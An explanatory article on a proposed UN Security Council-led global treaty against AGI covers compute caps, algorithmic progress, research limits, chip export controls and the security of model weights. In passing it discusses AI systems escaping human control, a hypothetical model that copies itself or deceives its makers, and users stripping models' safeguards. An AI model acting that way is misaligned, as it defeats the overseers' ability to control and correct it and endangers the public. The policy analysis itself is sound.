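# A global non-proliferation treaty on artificial general intelligence led by the UN Security Council

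## The proposal and its background

A global non-proliferation treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would oblige states not to build AGI or help anyone else build it. Some supporters want the UN Security Council to lead the treaty because the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. They fear that an AI system beyond human control could kill everyone. Their model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. A short post on an internet forum proposed the idea in those words in July 2023, but no full design with the Council in charge seems to exist.

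AGI here means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though draft treaties differ on the exact test. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at most or all such tasks. A treaty could try to control training compute and model weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

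### The July 2023 meeting and the post

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023, while it held the rotating presidency, as part of a wider British campaign on AI. According to Security Council Report (2023), which follows the Council's work, the United Kingdom asked in its concept note how members could promote safe development, how AI could help the UN's own peace work, and how the Council could better monitor the risk that AI would worsen conflicts.

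In the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), most speakers kept to disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and peacekeeping. Loss of control also came up. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of two invited experts, told members that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and suggested that the Council set up a working group. The other expert, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, focused on misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the lack of good tests. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

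Two members' statements matter most for the treaty idea. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that risks beyond human control must not occur and that humankind needed "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, warned that AI might soon no longer be safely controllable. He said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, it would be crucial to negotiate an intergovernmental treaty "to govern and monitor its use".

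Both statements are weaker in context. Zhang asked only for the capacity to pause, and in the same speech wanted countries to be free to set up AI governance suited to their national conditions. Gonçalves's treaty was conditional on evidence, covered the use of AI rather than banning its development, and gave the Council no stated role.

Other members doubted that the Council was the right forum. Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, and warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter. Ghana said that work on principles should not be left to the Council alone. Russia questioned the choice of forum and opposed any supranational oversight body for AI. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported that most of the diplomats endorsed the idea of a global governing mechanism, but that a legally binding resolution "remains distant".

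The next day Greg Colbourn, founder of a centre once known as the EA Hotel, wrote about the meeting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. Colbourn was encouraged that the Council had taken up AI as a threat, but thought that extinction by uncontrollable superintelligence had received about 1 per cent of the air time when it needed about 99. Colbourn wrote that the Council had to "put together a global non-proliferation treaty on AGI" if people were to have a reasonable chance of surviving the decade. The post, a one-minute read, gave no further details of the treaty, such as articles, inspections or penalties.

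In June 2023 Guterres had already told reporters that AI's own developers were calling it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. In a post on those remarks, *UN Secretary-General recognises existential threat from AI* (2023), Colbourn hoped for a chance to govern AI alongside biological and nuclear weapons.

### The argument for a rule that binds everyone

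The essay *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), published in October 2023, explains most of the reasons assumed in the July post. The argument has four steps.

The case for the treaty begins with the risk of losing control of AI. An AI that matched the best AI engineers could speed up work on its own successors, and a few rounds of this might produce superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. Colbourn listed four unsolved problems: specifying the right goals, making sure that training instils them, preventing misuse, and coordinating among many actors. Failure on any one of them could be fatal. Colbourn put the chance of extinction, given AGI, at roughly 90 per cent, and expected AGI within five years, based on a projection of training compute. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken around 10^25 FLOP in 2022. Effective compute, which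 counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, was growing about 10.5-fold a year (4.2 from more computing, times 2.5 from better algorithms). At that rate it would grow more than a thousandfold every three years, reaching about 10^28 FLOP in 2025 and 10^31 in 2028. Colbourn thought AGI would emerge somewhere in that range.

Many people who worry about AI reject these numbers. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) gave a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive that year. A commenter named Marcus Abramovitch replied that neither that chance nor the chance of doom given AGI was above 10 per cent, while still ranking AI risk among the most important things to work on. Another commenter, fergusq, objected to the definition. The forecast counted a system as AGI if it could pass a version of the Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and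 learn an old video game, and fergusq saw no sign in these tasks that such a system could improve itself. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do all four would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. Fergusq's objection is also a problem for a treaty, since a ban needs a test that separates the forbidden systems from clever but harmless ones.

The argument also holds at 10 per cent, where the expected loss is still around 800 million lives. Its second step is that one developer's failure would harm people everywhere, including those in countries with no AI industry and no say in whether to take the risk. No state could keep the danger out, because AI tools can cross borders with "very little trace", as Guterres told the UN Security Council in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also warned the Council in September 2026 of a danger that "none can contain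 alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Even a developer who accepts everything so far may see little point in stopping alone, because its competitors would continue. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are racing and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. If one drops out, the figure falls to about 19 per cent. The developer that stops gives up its whole position to reduce the risk by about four percentage points, a benefit it shares with its rivals, and even that disappears if another company takes its place. The same reasoning applies to states. Consistent with this, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN to set controls on the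 technology they were building. A company gives up much less by asking for a rule than by stopping without one, so the plea is only modest evidence that these firms would welcome a ban.

If no one will stop alone, a rule has to bind everyone at once. Colbourn argued that a serious pause might start out local or temporary but could not stay that way. It would have to last until experts agreed that AI could be made safe, or until a worldwide democratic vote chose to go ahead regardless. The essay cited as precedents the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs and the taboo on cloning people. In the comparison with nuclear weapons, graphics chips would correspond to uranium, and large clusters of them to enriched uranium. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offers an analogy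 for why the rule should come before AGI and not after some warning sign. A driver heading for a cliff in fog has reason to brake early because they do not know where the edge is.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about this last step. A commenter on the October essay, evhub, put the chance of doom at around 80 per cent but called global stops and pauses "basically unworkable". Evhub preferred that governments enforce responsible scaling policies, under which a company has to halt when tests find a dangerous capability that it cannot yet handle. Another commenter, Akash, asked what would happen if one company found signs that its model could copy itself or deceive its makers while several others were a few months behind. If only that company had to halt, the others would keep racing. Responsible scaling policies may therefore run into the same coordination problem later,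 with less time to solve it. Whether a global stop is workable depends much more on detection and enforcement than on these four steps.

### The Council and the nuclear model

The argument so far calls for a rule that covers every developer able to build AGI. It doesn't require the Security Council, since a treaty among the few countries that host those developers might be enough for a while. The Council is attractive because it can bind all UN members, impose sanctions and authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions.

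The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a decision of substance needs at least nine votes in favour. Any permanent member can veto such a decision by voting against it, or abstain if it dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council can debate AI far more easily than it can make decisions about it. Permanent members can use the veto to protect themselves or other states. This is a central difficulty for an AGI treaty because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

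People who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent usually mean the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and was extended indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967, which also hold the permanent seats on the Council. They promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others acquire them, and to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty affirms its right to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA verifies that these other parties keep this commitment by inspecting their nuclear material and facilities. If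 it finds a state in breach of its safeguards obligations, its governing board reports the matter to the Council, which decides what to do, subject to the veto. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

Colbourn's phrase uses the word "non-proliferation", but the argument behind it supports a prohibition. Non-proliferation keeps a capability from those who lack it, and the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. If AGI is as dangerous in American or Chinese hands as in anyone else's, the treaty has to ban it for everyone. The Security Council's permanent members would then have to police themselves first, which the NPT has never required of them.

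### What "Council-led" could mean

The Council might sponsor a negotiation by calling on states to draw up a treaty, perhaps after the five permanent members had agreed on an outline. Governments would then sign and ratify the text in the ordinary way. The phrase "put together" fits this reading best. The Council's influence would be political, and a state that refused to ratify would not be bound by the ban. American and Soviet negotiators did most of the drafting of the NPT at a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the General Assembly, not the Security Council, commended the treaty to states in 1968.

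Alternatively, the Council might impose the duties through a Chapter VII resolution, which would bind every UN member without ratification. This would suit the urgency of Colbourn's appeal. It also has a partial precedent in Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. But any permanent member could veto the resolution.

The Council might instead enforce a treaty that others had written, much as it handles breaches that the IAEA reports. States could then conclude the treaty without a Council vote, but if inspectors later caught a violator, a permanent member that wanted to protect it could veto enforcement.

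Someone can support one of these arrangements without supporting the others, and much of the case for or against putting the Council in charge depends on which one is meant. Colbourn's post did not choose among them. The fuller drafts give the Council a smaller role than the post did and rely on promises among states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, would have the parties limit training compute and ban human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, on principles taken partly from the NPT. *AGI governance* (2025), from the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, instead recommends a UN framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI.

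Campaigners have also turned to national governments. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and the United Kingdom. In a January 2026 appeal, Colbourn still called for a global treaty banning superintelligence but no longer mentioned the Security Council.

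## What states would agree not to build

The central promise of an AGI treaty would depend on whether it aimed at non-proliferation or prohibition. The NPT's first article forbids nuclear-weapon states to spread their weapons, but it does not stop them from building more for themselves. An AGI treaty on the same lines would need a cut-off date like the NPT's, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. States whose developers had trained a sufficiently advanced model by the cut-off could continue developing AGI, and every other state would renounce it.

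The United States and China would probably both be on the favoured side of that line, which would make the treaty easier for them to accept. The treaty might still reduce the danger, because fewer developers would be racing. In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of racing developers from five to two would lower the combined risk from about 23 per cent to about 10 per cent. But people in the states that had renounced AGI would also bear the remaining risk, and it could be higher than 10 per cent because the two remaining developers would be the ones closest to dangerous capabilities.

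The most complete draft of a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would commit states not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. This would bind the United States and China as much as any other party, although both would have special powers in running the agreement. Parties would also give up activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

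Scher and colleagues deliberately made this promise stronger than the NPT's because the nuclear regime has survived four more states acquiring nuclear weapons after the original five, whereas a single superintelligence anywhere would make their treaty fail. There is little precedent for banning a technology before it exists. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans using or transferring such weapons but not testing them.

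Campaigners have moved in the same direction. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), their public statements had shifted from "pause" to "prohibition" by late 2025.

### Capability or compute

A ban defined by capability directly targets what people fear. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines AGI as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" that is not confined to a narrow field. Every party to the treaty would have to prohibit the development and use of AGI for both civilian and military purposes. The definition does not specify which humans set the standard, how many tasks make a wide variety, or who assesses the system.

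These gaps began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Australian specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used only in technical papers.

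Test scores would not settle which systems to ban either. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If a treaty banned systems that scored 90 per cent or more, the same model weights would be legal with the standard software but illegal with the software that preserved reasoning.

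*A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a more careful definition, based on a broad collection of cognitive tasks. It recommends reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses because a single total could mislead. A profile makes sense for research but is awkward for a treaty, which needs a threshold that a system either meets or does not.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by its effect, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, and any capability test would come after training, when the forbidden system already exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore limit training compute and add a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to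 build superintelligence.

A treaty could cap training compute, which developers can estimate before a run begins. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can look for. But compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so a cap could treat models with different abilities alike. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with the same amount of training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI.

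A limit on computation also needs a carefully defined unit. The 2023 draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with shorter, less precise numbers could argue that its operations counted for less or not at all. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### The thresholds in two drafts

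The two drafts share a cap of 10^24 FLOP but differ on much else.

| | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training under supervision | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with prior approval and monitoring |
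| Banned by name | AGI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous AI | Superintelligence |
| Existing models above the cap | Possession and use banned | Use allowed |
| AI research | No restriction | Some research banned or monitored |

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They expected models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and even with somewhat better ones. They set the monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Reaching it takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

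Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the 10^24 FLOP threshold in mid-2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The drafts treat existing models differently. Under the 2023 draft, states would prohibit the possession and use of any system above the cap. Taken literally, this would have outlawed GPT-4, which was trained with around 10^25 FLOP, as soon as the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from running models whose weights are already public. They would allow existing models to stay in use but limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody could make them much stronger.

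There are precedents for setting a limit below what states already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union phased out more than four thousand warheads. A similar limit on AI would be harder to verify, because an inspector can watch a ship being broken up but may never see every copy of a model.

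Other proposals set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which named a threshold: MIRI's, one that banned training above 10^25 FLOP, and two that banned it above 10^27. Miotti was lead author on one of the last two, so his own limit rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025. A lower threshold leaves a wider margin of safety, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that it is harder to enforce, because a violator needs a smaller facility and more actors can afford one.

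In existing law, training-compute thresholds only trigger extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on further obligations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The outright ban MIRI proposes starts at a tenth of that level.

### A worked example

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

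compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the cap in both drafts. To comply, the developer could either cut the data to about 2.4 trillion tokens or shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters, leaving the other unchanged.

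Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than twelve years to train the 70-billion-parameter model. MIRI's draft leaves groups of chips up to this size unmonitored. A violator with so few chips would need years to train a large model, though better algorithms could shorten that time.

### How a fixed cap wears out

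Better algorithms and data reduce the compute a developer needs for a given level of capability. Anson Ho's best guess in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay is that the requirement falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the capability of a present-day run of 10^26 after two years. That would take almost seven years if efficiency doubled each year, and about fourteen months if it rose fiftyfold. To keep forbidding the same capability at the tenfold rate, states would have to lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP after one year and to 10^22 after two. Sixteen chips that would have needed two years to reach the original cap could then reach the new one in about a week.

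Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because data is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and warns that a careless version of its method could report an improvement of 5^12 times, or about 240 million times, in a year.

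It is also unclear whether past rates of algorithmic progress would continue under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, a cap that stops developers from scaling up would also slow the progress that undermines the cap. The evidence is suggestive at best. Epoch AI points out that the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that its conclusions extrapolate to 10^23.

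Improvements in data could continue in any case. One method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. MIRI's draft would let models already above the cap stay in use, and developers could try to distil them into new models below it. The main obstacle would be the draft's list of approved training methods, which applies only above 10^22 FLOP.

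Both drafts provide for revision. Under the 2023 draft, the parties would review the cap in Geneva at least once a year, and a future agency would take over adjusting it. The agency could lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. If progress were tenfold each year, a cap set at one yearly review would be ten times too loose by the next.

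MIRI's draft allows a faster response by letting the head of its technical agency change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by the governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. At the tenfold rate, progress over thirty days is only about 20 per cent, so a delay of that length does little harm. The veto is a bigger problem, because a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve, and either country could keep it fixed by refusing to agree to a change. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It leaves the decision to a majority of a fifteen-seat council, which avoids the veto but would require both countries to accept being outvoted.

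### Reasoning at run time and smaller models

Some capability comes from computing done after training. A model can reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work as an agent with tools and memory. In Ansari's example, a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computing at run time. Both drafts would allow the second model.

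Ansari reviews other ways around a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Defenders of thresholds mostly concede that measuring compute is not enough on its own. They see it as a first filter for regulators to choose which models to examine, followed by capability tests and monitoring after release.

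That answer suits regulation better than a ban, because a regulator can examine a model after training and then impose conditions. MIRI's draft uses some of this approach for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its technical agency could inspect the code and data, ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if worrying capabilities appeared. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not face these checks.

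*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers another reply, which is that if dangerous reasoning takes a great deal of computing at run time, it may only be feasible in large data centres that inspectors already watch. This is plausible for the hardest problems today, but the protection weakens as models become more efficient. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

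States could also monitor what people do with models. Fifteen of the twenty monitoring mechanisms that Ansari assessed are based on commercial technology in use today. They work against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running its own models, which is the most important case for a treaty.

### Restricting research

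A compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their list covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical agency would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, which means allowed under monitoring. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted.

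The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is broader, restricting all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning and any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or efficient. The 2023 draft defines "algorithmic improvement" but places no limit on it, so it can counter such improvement only by repeatedly lowering the cap.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 7.2, or roughly two years of progress at the older estimate of threefold a year. Steady progress would give the parties time to see the cap failing, but a jump of that size might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would never apply to it.

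One objection to banning research is that it would also ban inquiry and publication, and that governments enforcing the ban may have other motives. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that tracking researchers and monitoring computing could serve authoritarian ends. But they argue that the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

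The precedents for restricting research are mixed. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, which shows that a government can hold back civilian research for a time but may eventually give up. The most encouraging precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, though their restraint was self-imposed.

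AI research would be harder to contain than early nuclear research, because the knowledge is already spread across private companies. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier methods. States could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. These checks would work far less well if AI systems could do the research instead of people.

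### If some systems already count as AGI

If a treaty banned AGI by name at the end of 2026, states would immediately dispute whether its leading members were already in breach. GPT-6 Astra plausibly meets the 2023 definition on a loose reading. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after the problem had stood for 167 years. It also reports that people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. A government that wanted to keep its models could therefore argue that they fall short of AGI, and the treaty's wording would not clearly rule that out.

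States could avoid this dispute by banning further advances in AI instead of AGI itself. They could ban superintelligence, cap new training runs and limit the further training of existing models, as in MIRI's draft. Under MIRI's limit, a later training run on an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute needed to train a 10^26 FLOP model. People could keep using today's models and companies could keep earning income from them, which might make the treaty easier to accept.

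Such a freeze assumes that today's models cannot do much to create their successors. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true in August 2025, and they wanted to stop before anyone built AGI that could automate AI research. The assumption is weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, added very-high-effort code to the project on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This is indirect evidence from one project, and it measures programming more than the invention of new methods. Phil Trammell also argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. Still, a treaty written now could not safely assume that existing models make no difference to the pace of research.

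The parties would then have to forbid certain uses of existing models, above all AI research. Barnett describes two ways to enforce this. Inspectors could look for prohibited work on the chips or verify that they run only approved models. Either would be much more intrusive than watching for large training runs. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so monitoring would have to reach small sites as well as large ones.

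The most drastic option would be to withdraw the models, as the 2023 draft implies for anything above its cap. A state could switch off a public service and announce that it had deleted the weights, but Barnett notes that there is no known way to prove this to a rival. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

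## Stopping the spread of chips, models and methods

A state could keep a promise not to build AGI and still sell the necessary chips to a state that had made no such promise. The NPT closes the equivalent gap for nuclear weapons by barring parties from supplying a non-nuclear state with fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs), or with equipment for making it, unless international safeguards apply. An AGI treaty would need similar rules for chips, chipmaking machines, model weights and training methods. It would also have to cover a model's outputs, because a rival can use them to train a partial copy of the model.

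### Denying AI to rogue actors

Some supporters of non-proliferation oppose a general ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They worry that rogue actors could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Under their plan, the United States and China would both keep developing AI, and the threat of sabotage by the other would deter each from seeking dominance.

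Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of non-proliferation. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling. Companies would guard model weights and research ideas against theft. Companies would also train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and check who their customers are before unlocking sensitive abilities, so that a virologist with a legitimate project could get help that an anonymous account could not. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on this out of self-interest. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

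None of these measures would stop a leading developer from losing control of its own system, which is the danger behind Colbourn's appeal. Hendrycks and colleagues take that danger seriously but reject a moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against a treaty with inspectors, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that rivals could demand inspections of each other's projects. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether verification could work.

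Even if a treaty banned the leading states from developing AGI, it would still need to control the transfer of chips, models and methods to other states. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Denying chips to states outside the treaty could lengthen that time.

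### Chips and the machines that make them

Under MIRI's draft, a technical agency would have to authorise and track all trade in AI chips. It would normally approve sales between parties and refuse sales to states outside the agreement. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer, and Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Any transfer of these machines, even between parties, would need the consent of the whole governing council. Read literally, this would let China block the delivery of a Dutch lithography machine to a factory in Arizona. The council could also limit annual world production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling.

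Existing US export controls require licences for advanced chips, largely to keep them from China, which would be a founding partner under MIRI's draft. Chinese customers can get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. MIRI's draft would allow outsiders to rent chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor what the chips were used for.

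Chips also leak through smuggling. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had deployed new technology to detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang wrote that he had not believed it was diverting them to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Hendrycks and colleagues had described a very similar hypothetical case in 2025, in which a facility in Singapore acquires chips under a valid licence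 and reroutes them to China.

Nobody has publicly established how many chips have been smuggled. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists this among the questions the hearing left open. But under a low compute cap, even a small leak would matter. A thousand H100s would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. Running at full speed, they could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about twelve days. They would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a shipment this small wouldn't help a company catch up with the frontier, but it could be used to break the treaty's cap about thirty times a year.

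Chips could be made harder to misuse after they are sold. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could measure how long signals take to arrive from several known landmarks to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off if it had been moved to a country where it was not allowed. It could also stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed a cryptographic permit. They expect these measures to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but do not claim they would be foolproof.

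The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the door "must be slammed shut" on chips going to China. Under a treaty like MIRI's, senators like him would have to accept chip sales to China as long as inspectors could track the chips.

### Model weights

A treaty could forbid states to transfer or publish the weights of any model above an agreed level, and oblige them to make companies protect those weights from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues have already proposed a more modest international agreement, against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. At present, protection depends mainly on the companies that own the models.

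How well a company must protect its model weights depends on who might steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could keep weights from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who want to release them on principle. They call security against a superpower "implausible". It could take years of extreme effort, and companies would have to move their staff to an isolated site and dismiss many foreign researchers. They also suggest less demanding defences. For example, a company could bluff that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so that a thief would hesitate to use them. These defences may be good enough for a plan that aims only at rogue actors, but they are not good enough for a treaty that must also stop China and the United States from stealing each other's models.

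The developer of an open-weight model publishes it for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal it. Huang defended open models in his testimony, arguing that they help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. But users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies once people have downloaded them.

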